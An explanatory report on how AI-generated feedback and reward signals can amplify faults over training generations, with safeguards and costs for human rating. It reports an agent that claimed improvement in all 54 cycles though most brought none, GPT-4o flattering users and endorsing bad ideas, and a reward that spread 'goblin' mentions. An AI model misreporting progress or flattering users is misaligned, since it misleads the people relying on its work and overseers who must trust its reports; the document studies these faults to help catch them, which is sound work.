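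ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which had instructions to use playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins roughly 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of this, but the training had strengthened it. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the versions with creature words higher. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, which were probably just common in answers that sounded playful.

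The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to samples with them. OpenAI describes how the habit could reinforce itself. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers contain creature words, so the model starts to use those words more often. Some of its answers then become examples for further fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use them.

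OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company had retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy setting, yet it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit such mentions.

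In this case, a small quirk grew over several releases and continued after the setting that had encouraged it was gone. The evidence for the reward's role is good, because the audit compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker, because although the creature words were in the reused data, OpenAI doesn't report training a model without that data to measure its effect. It also doesn't give the absolute frequency of the words, so "goblin" could still have been rare after a 175% rise.

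The case also doesn't show that an AI judge caused the problem, because OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy reward. It could have been a language model working from instructions or a reward model fitted to people's choices, and either could have learned to associate creatures with playfulness. The case does show that a narrow reward can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and that a company with enormous numbers of users can take months to find out why. Goblins are also easy to search for, but a keyword search wouldn't find a slight tendency to agree with the user or to sound surer than the evidence allows.

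### When the feedback comes from people

OpenAI had run into that kind of fault a year earlier. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

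The ratings came from real people, who often like to hear that they are right, so replacing an AI judge with this kind of human signal would, if anything, have made sycophancy more likely. Despite the problem, the model did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, whose reactions presumably had the same bias as the ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

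The GPT-4o case involved one update, so it shows a human signal reinforcing a fault but not a fault growing over generations. But continual training on such ratings would supply the constant preference that Roe and colleagues built into their DPO experiment, and they name sycophancy as a natural candidate for amplification by user feedback. A quick thumbs-up from a flattered user is also very different from the judgement of a rater who has instructions, time to check the answer and no personal stake in being praised.

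## Where to keep human raters and how to stop errors building up

A careful human rater is worth paying for only where the AI judge can't do the same job. The acceptance test shows which types of prompt the AI judge can handle overall, but people should still rate some comparisons within those types.

### Comparisons that people should judge

The case for keeping human raters is clearest on contested values. No reference answer exists for how bluntly a chatbot should talk about religion, so a label comparing two responses on the subject reflects the taste of whoever the company has decided to follow. An AI judge will apply much the same taste to 100,000 comparisons. With human raters, disagreement is visible, provided the developer stores every vote and not just the majority. Someone still has to choose which people to ask, and experiments can't settle that choice.

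Human raters are harder to find for specialist questions. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on decisions that European executives face, favours human evaluation for open-ended tasks like these. It tried only one AI judge, so it is weak evidence against AI judges in general. It also notes that another expert panel would produce different numbers, and that organisers lose access to the original experts over time. A developer who plans to repeat such a test should have some of the same experts return each time, so that a change of panel isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

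Human raters should label the first 400 or so pairs of any new kind of task, because nobody has yet measured how well the AI judge agrees with people on it. Those labels then serve as the judge's acceptance test.

Sometimes an answer doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge it. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly change a piece of work while a hidden simulation of users measured whether each change helped. When the agent judged its own work, it claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no gain or a loss. A strong AI judge that read the whole work and every change did little better, since 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse. On a task where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge stopped accepting false progress. This was a small pilot with simulated users and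 no training. Human raters reading the same text might have been fooled too, so when the work doesn't show whether it has succeeded, the developer should pay to measure the result, such as by running the program or watching real users, before paying for more ratings.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

On prompts that the judge handles well, most of its labels are right, and paying people to confirm them is wasteful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way to find the pairs that a judge has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those labels. For each pair they then calculated

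margin = s(answer GPT-4o preferred) − s(answer it rejected)

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern that the reward model found in the rest of the data. If the margin is near or below zero, either no clear feature distinguishes the answers or GPT-4o judged this pair differently from similar ones. The researchers reversed the labels with the most negative margins without asking anyone, and sent those with the next-lowest margins to human raters. They trained a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels with high margins. They left out many of the doubtful AI labels, then repeated the process.

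They did this on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the full dataset. The win rates in the table compare a small model trained on these labels with the same model before that training.

| | Helpful and harmless conversation | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, as a share of the full dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
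| Accuracy after routing | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, routed labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The conversation dataset has 161,000 pairs, so 6% is 9,660 labels, or $9,660 at $1 each instead of $161,000.

A real project would probably save less. The researchers used existing human labels instead of new raters, and they first reversed the labels that disagreed with a reward model trained on the full human set. These made up 25% of the labels in the conversation data and 20% in the summaries. This step needs all the human labels that routing is supposed to make unnecessary. It also removes the labels that are hardest for a reward model to fit, which makes the remaining ones easier to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, picked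 the winners. When the researchers trained on the original conversation labels, the win rate was only 51.0%, so the correction raised the win rate by more than the routed labels' lead over all-human labels.

One run in the same experiments used no human labels, and GPT-4o mini supplied the first labels instead. Accuracy on the conversation data rose from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds of cleaning up the AI labels. With human labels it reached 87.7%, but only because the researchers gave those labels extra weight and dropped doubtful AI ones. Without these two steps it was 75.8%, even though people had by then labelled about a fifth of the pairs in use. So a developer who mixes 20% human labels into the training data can't assume that those labels have 20% of the influence.

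Routing also misses errors that the judge makes consistently. If the judge always prefers padded answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too, every such label gets a high margin, and none of those pairs reaches a person. Xu and colleagues do have people check some confident labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most 161 conversation pairs. A developer should also send people a larger random sample. Only the random sample gives an unbiased agreement rate, because the routed pairs are unusually hard.

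Developers can also choose which answers to pair up in the first place. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated raters who ranked 100 items by comparing two at a time. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments and favours pairs with a high value of

p × (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. A pair at 50% scores 0.25 and a pair at 90% scores 0.09, so the close contest counts as almost three times as informative. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. The simulation let any item meet any other, whereas raters compare answers to the same prompt, of which there may be only two or four. The saving on real preference data is therefore likely to be much smaller. Close contests are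 also the pairs on which real people disagree most.

### A judge from another family

Another way to find doubtful pairs is to label all 100,000 again with a second judge, a $2 model from another developer, which costs $454. People then decide the pairs where the two judges' labels differ.

How well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%. People settle the disagreements, but about 6% of the labels the judges agreed on are still wrong. If the judges share more errors and are both wrong on 12% of pairs, they disagree on only 16%. This halves the cost of human rating, but 14% of the agreed labels are now wrong, so a low rate of disagreement can be a sign of shared errors.

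Judges from different families share some biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models from four providers and found that all of them favoured certain styles of answer, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76. Three preferred longer answers, but GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Pairing Claude with one of the three would send many disagreements about length to human raters, but both judges might still favour the same polished style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also notes that earlier work finds errors in the same directions across families, although its own experiments used only one family. A judge from another family still protects against self-preference and preference leakage, as long as it has no hidden connection to the policy.

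### Keeping an old judge for comparison

When a new model takes over as judge, the standard of judgement can shift unintentionally. A developer can detect this by keeping one old judge frozen, with the same parameters and instructions, and having the old and new judges label a fixed set of pairs of answers that people have also labelled. If the old judge picks the longer answer 58% of the time, the new one 66% and people 55%, the eight-point rise must come from the new judge, because the answers haven't changed. A rented model can serve as the frozen judge only while the provider keeps that exact version available.

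Freezing a judge stops its standard from drifting but preserves its existing mistakes. If it adds 0.5 to the scores of padded answers, it will still do so in the tenth generation, and a policy trained on those scores will still be rewarded for padding. The old judge should therefore be used to measure the loop, not to supply its labels. Its measurements will still have a weakness, since later models may have learned what it scores highly through the labels it gave earlier models.

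An old judge can also mark a better model down. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A answers those 80 correctly plus 5 of the other 20, and Model B answers them correctly plus 15 of the other 20. On those last 20 questions, every correct answer contradicts the judge and is marked wrong, so the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. The proof assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the models are right wherever the judge is right. Real rankings don't reverse this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on a large multiple-choice test, to mark ten leading models, the models' order still changed a great deal.

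### How many human labels a judge can save in testing

People can correct a judge's errors without relabelling everything. Suppose the judge rates a new model's answers as satisfactory on 70% of 100,000 prompts. On 1,000 other prompts, which people also check, the judge approves 71% of answers and people approve 64%. The judge's approval rate is seven points too high, so the corrected estimate is 63%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives an unbiased estimate however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

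The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the 1,000 human checks. Dorner and colleagues show that the judge can stretch them by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The factor is therefore at most two, and the developer needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge, even if it collects a billion AI verdicts.

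The proof assumes that people score each answer as either acceptable or not, that the human checks are a random sample, and that the estimation method is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's answers that are acceptable. This last comparison is a fair measure of whether the judge or the model is more capable only if judging the task is about as hard as doing it. The researchers also extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for this correction method.

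Two is the best case, and many judges do much worse. In this invented example, 80% of a model's answers are acceptable, and each of the three judges agrees with people 80% of the time.

| Judge | Good answers it approves | Bad answers it rejects | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 1,120 |
| Strict | 75% | 100% | 1,600 |

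The agreement rate doesn't show the difference between these judges, which is another reason to record separately how often a judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

Preference tests between two equally good models usually fall outside the theorem, because the new model's score is then 50% and most judges agree with people more often than that. The formula still applies, and if the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 75% then gives a factor of 1.33, 85% gives 1.96 and 90% gives 2.78. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two on a chat evaluation but never reached it. On the multiple-choice test, judges that gave plain verdicts exceeded two only when they marked a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B.

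Larger savings are possible where checking a task is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises to fourfold. Sampling different kinds of prompt separately may help a little. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's rates of false approval and correct approval into the estimate. This method might beat the limit if a developer reliably knows those rates from another source, because the limit covers only methods that assume nothing about them. The limit doesn't apply to training labels, so a developer can train on 100,000 AI labels and still need almost as many human labels as before to test the result.

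### The size of the human test set

To see whether a new judge is worse than the old one, the developer needs enough human labels to tell a real fall from luck. Suppose agreement drops from 75% to 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the developer needs

7.85 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.03² ≈ 3,400

comparisons for each judge, if each gets its own sample. The 7.85 is a standard constant for those two percentages. At $5 per comparison, roughly what 2.27 labels cost at $2.20 each, a sample costs $17,000 and the two together cost $34,000.

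Testing both judges on the same pairs is much cheaper. An unusually hard pair then hurts both judges equally, and only the pairs on which one matches people and the other doesn't tell the developer anything. Hu and Tang give the variance of the measured difference as (q − Δ²) / n, where q is the share of such pairs, Δ is the true difference and n is the number of pairs. The required number becomes

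7.85 × (q − 0.03²) / 0.03²

| Share of pairs on which exactly one judge matches people | Pairs needed | Cost at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | $2,100 |
| 10% | 860 | $4,300 |
| 20% | 1,740 | $8,700 |
| 39% (the judges' results are unrelated) | 3,400 | $17,000 |

Two successive judges from the same family will probably be near the top of the table. At 10%, the developer could test four types of prompt separately for the price of one independent sample. Even in the worst case, using one set of human labels for both judges halves the cost of labelling.

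The answers in reused pairs come from an old policy, so the developer still needs some new pairs in every generation. Scores on reused pairs also become inflated once anyone has used those pairs to choose between prompts or models. Hu and Tang found this in two published tools for optimising prompts, whose validation scores on 16 questions overstated the real gains by 26 and 7 points. The people who tune the judge should therefore see only a pass or a fail from the final test. This restriction may do little harm. In the pilot by Park and Choi, an agent that saw only whether each change had been accepted did almost as well as one that saw the measurements, scoring 110 against 113.

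The labels must also come from humans. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, experts scored only 15 of the 54 code projects used for testing, and a model calibrated on their scores rated the other 39. The paper acknowledges this weakness, which would be serious in a self-reinforcing loop because the test could drift along with the judge.

### Fresh labels, restarts and searches

A test set can reveal a growing error but can't reduce it. Fresh human labels can reduce it by pulling each new model back towards people's preferences. In the earlier illustration, where a bias grew by a fifth in each generation, more than about 17% of the labels had to come from people to stop the growth. Nobody has measured the growth factor for a real loop, so no share is known to be safe. A developer can start at 20%, split between doubtful pairs and random ones, and raise it if the gap between the judge and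 people keeps widening.

Restarting each generation from the initial model has better experimental support. Roe and colleagues found that it mostly stopped DPO from amplifying traits. A restart discards the bias stored in the previous model's parameters, along with useful learning, but any bias in the training data returns. To keep the useful learning, the developer can train on the data from all rounds so far, which makes the fifth round five times as long as the first. Five rounds then take 15 times as much computation as the first round, instead of 5 times.

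Searching the training data can catch some of what a restart leaves behind. OpenAI traced its models' references to goblins only after users had seen them. A developer could look earlier by counting the pairs in which each word appears only in the winning answer and those in which it appears only in the losing one. Suppose "goblin" appears only in the winner in 300 pairs and only in the loser in 180. If the word made no difference, the gap of 120 would have a standard deviation of √480, or about 22, so it is 5.5 standard deviations from zero. That is convincing even if the developer tests 50,000 words, whereas the usual 5% threshold would produce about 2,500 false alarms. Someone then has to decide whether the word itself affects the judge's choice or just appears more often in better answers. The same count works for sentence openings, emojis and headings, but a tendency to agree with the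 user has no fixed wording and needs its own set of test prompts.

The table gives rough costs for a generation with 100,000 training pairs.

| Safeguard | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human test set | $17,000 once for 3,400 pairs, then $8,000 per generation for 1,600 new ones | Tested in loops that rewrite instructions; reasoned for training |
| Fresh human labels | $20,000 for a 20% share at $1 | Tested on single datasets; reasoned over generations |
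| Judge from another family | $454, plus human labels for disputed pairs | Bias comparisons only; no test over generations |
| Frozen older judge | About $20 | Reasoned |
| Restart from the initial model | None, or several times the computation if old data stays in | Tested on one small model with artificial traits |
| Search for repeated quirks | A day or two of an engineer's time | Used by OpenAI to diagnose a fault; untested as prevention |
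| Stopping rules | Delays and abandoned runs | Reasoned |

### Rules for stopping

A team should write down before a training run which results would make it stop, because it may find reasons to ignore a bad result once it has paid for the run. Reasonable triggers are a three-point fall in agreement between AI and human raters on any type of prompt, fewer answers that people find satisfactory even as they prefer the new model's style, and two model generations in a row with no gain in a blind human comparison.

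Each generation should be compared with the first as well as the previous one. If agreement falls by one point each time, a test built to detect a three-point drop will probably miss each step, but the total drop reaches three points after three steps.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Using a 0.5% level lowers this to about 5%, but needs 70% more pairs. It may be cheaper to buy a second sample after a first alarm and stop only if the fall shows up again.

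The team also has to keep its earlier models. In Park and Choi's experiment, the loop that relied on the agent's own verdicts kept accepting harmful changes and ended 19% below its best result. An outside measurement and a saved copy would have made it possible to return to that result. Stopping rules limit damage but shouldn't be expected to produce better models, since the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried gave no reliable improvement over complete runs.

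### From rating answers to writing criteria

The human work that remains is changing, for reasons that can be hard to establish. One example is GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company that supplies raters for Google's AI products. It had around 1,800 of these raters in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), when a union filed a federal complaint that GlobalLogic had restricted talk about pay and fired a worker for starting conversations about it. That August, more than 200 contractors at GlobalLogic and other staffing firms lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Some alleged that the companies wanted to silence protests over pay and conditions.

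*Wired* broke the story of the layoffs. Goreja (2025), summarising it, writes that some workers feared they had trained the systems that replaced them. Secondhand accounts differ on who was building those systems. SightsIn Plus describes internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic may have been developing tools to automate rating, while Tom's Hardware attributes the work to Google and adds that it wasn't clear whether the AI rater was mature enough to take over. The stated reason for the layoffs was that the project was winding down. Google replied that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. None of these accounts establishes that AI feedback caused the layoffs, because a plan to automate a job doesn't show that automation ended it.

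These raters were also skilled workers, whose jobs were not the obvious first ones to automate. The "super rater" programme required a master's degree or a doctorate, and the work included rewriting answers as well as rating them. GlobalLogic's direct hires earned $28 to $32 an hour, compared with $18 to $22 for people doing the same work through agencies.

Companies are paying more for people who write tasks and rubrics, and Mercor's rapid growth reflects part of that spending. A rubric can cost much less than having an expert read every answer, because it can be reused. Suppose an expert who costs the client $150 an hour spends an hour on a rubric for one prompt, and the policy answers that prompt 80 times during training. The rubric costs $1.88 per answer, plus a fraction of a cent for a small judge to apply it. Reading the same 80 answers at three minutes each would take the expert four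 hours and cost $600.

A careless rubric, like a careless principle in a constitution, does far more damage than a careless rating. A rubric that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction makes the grades for all 80 answers wrong. Before training, a second expert should rank a few answers without seeing the rubric. If that ranking differs from the order of the rubric scores, the two experts need to find out which of them missed something.
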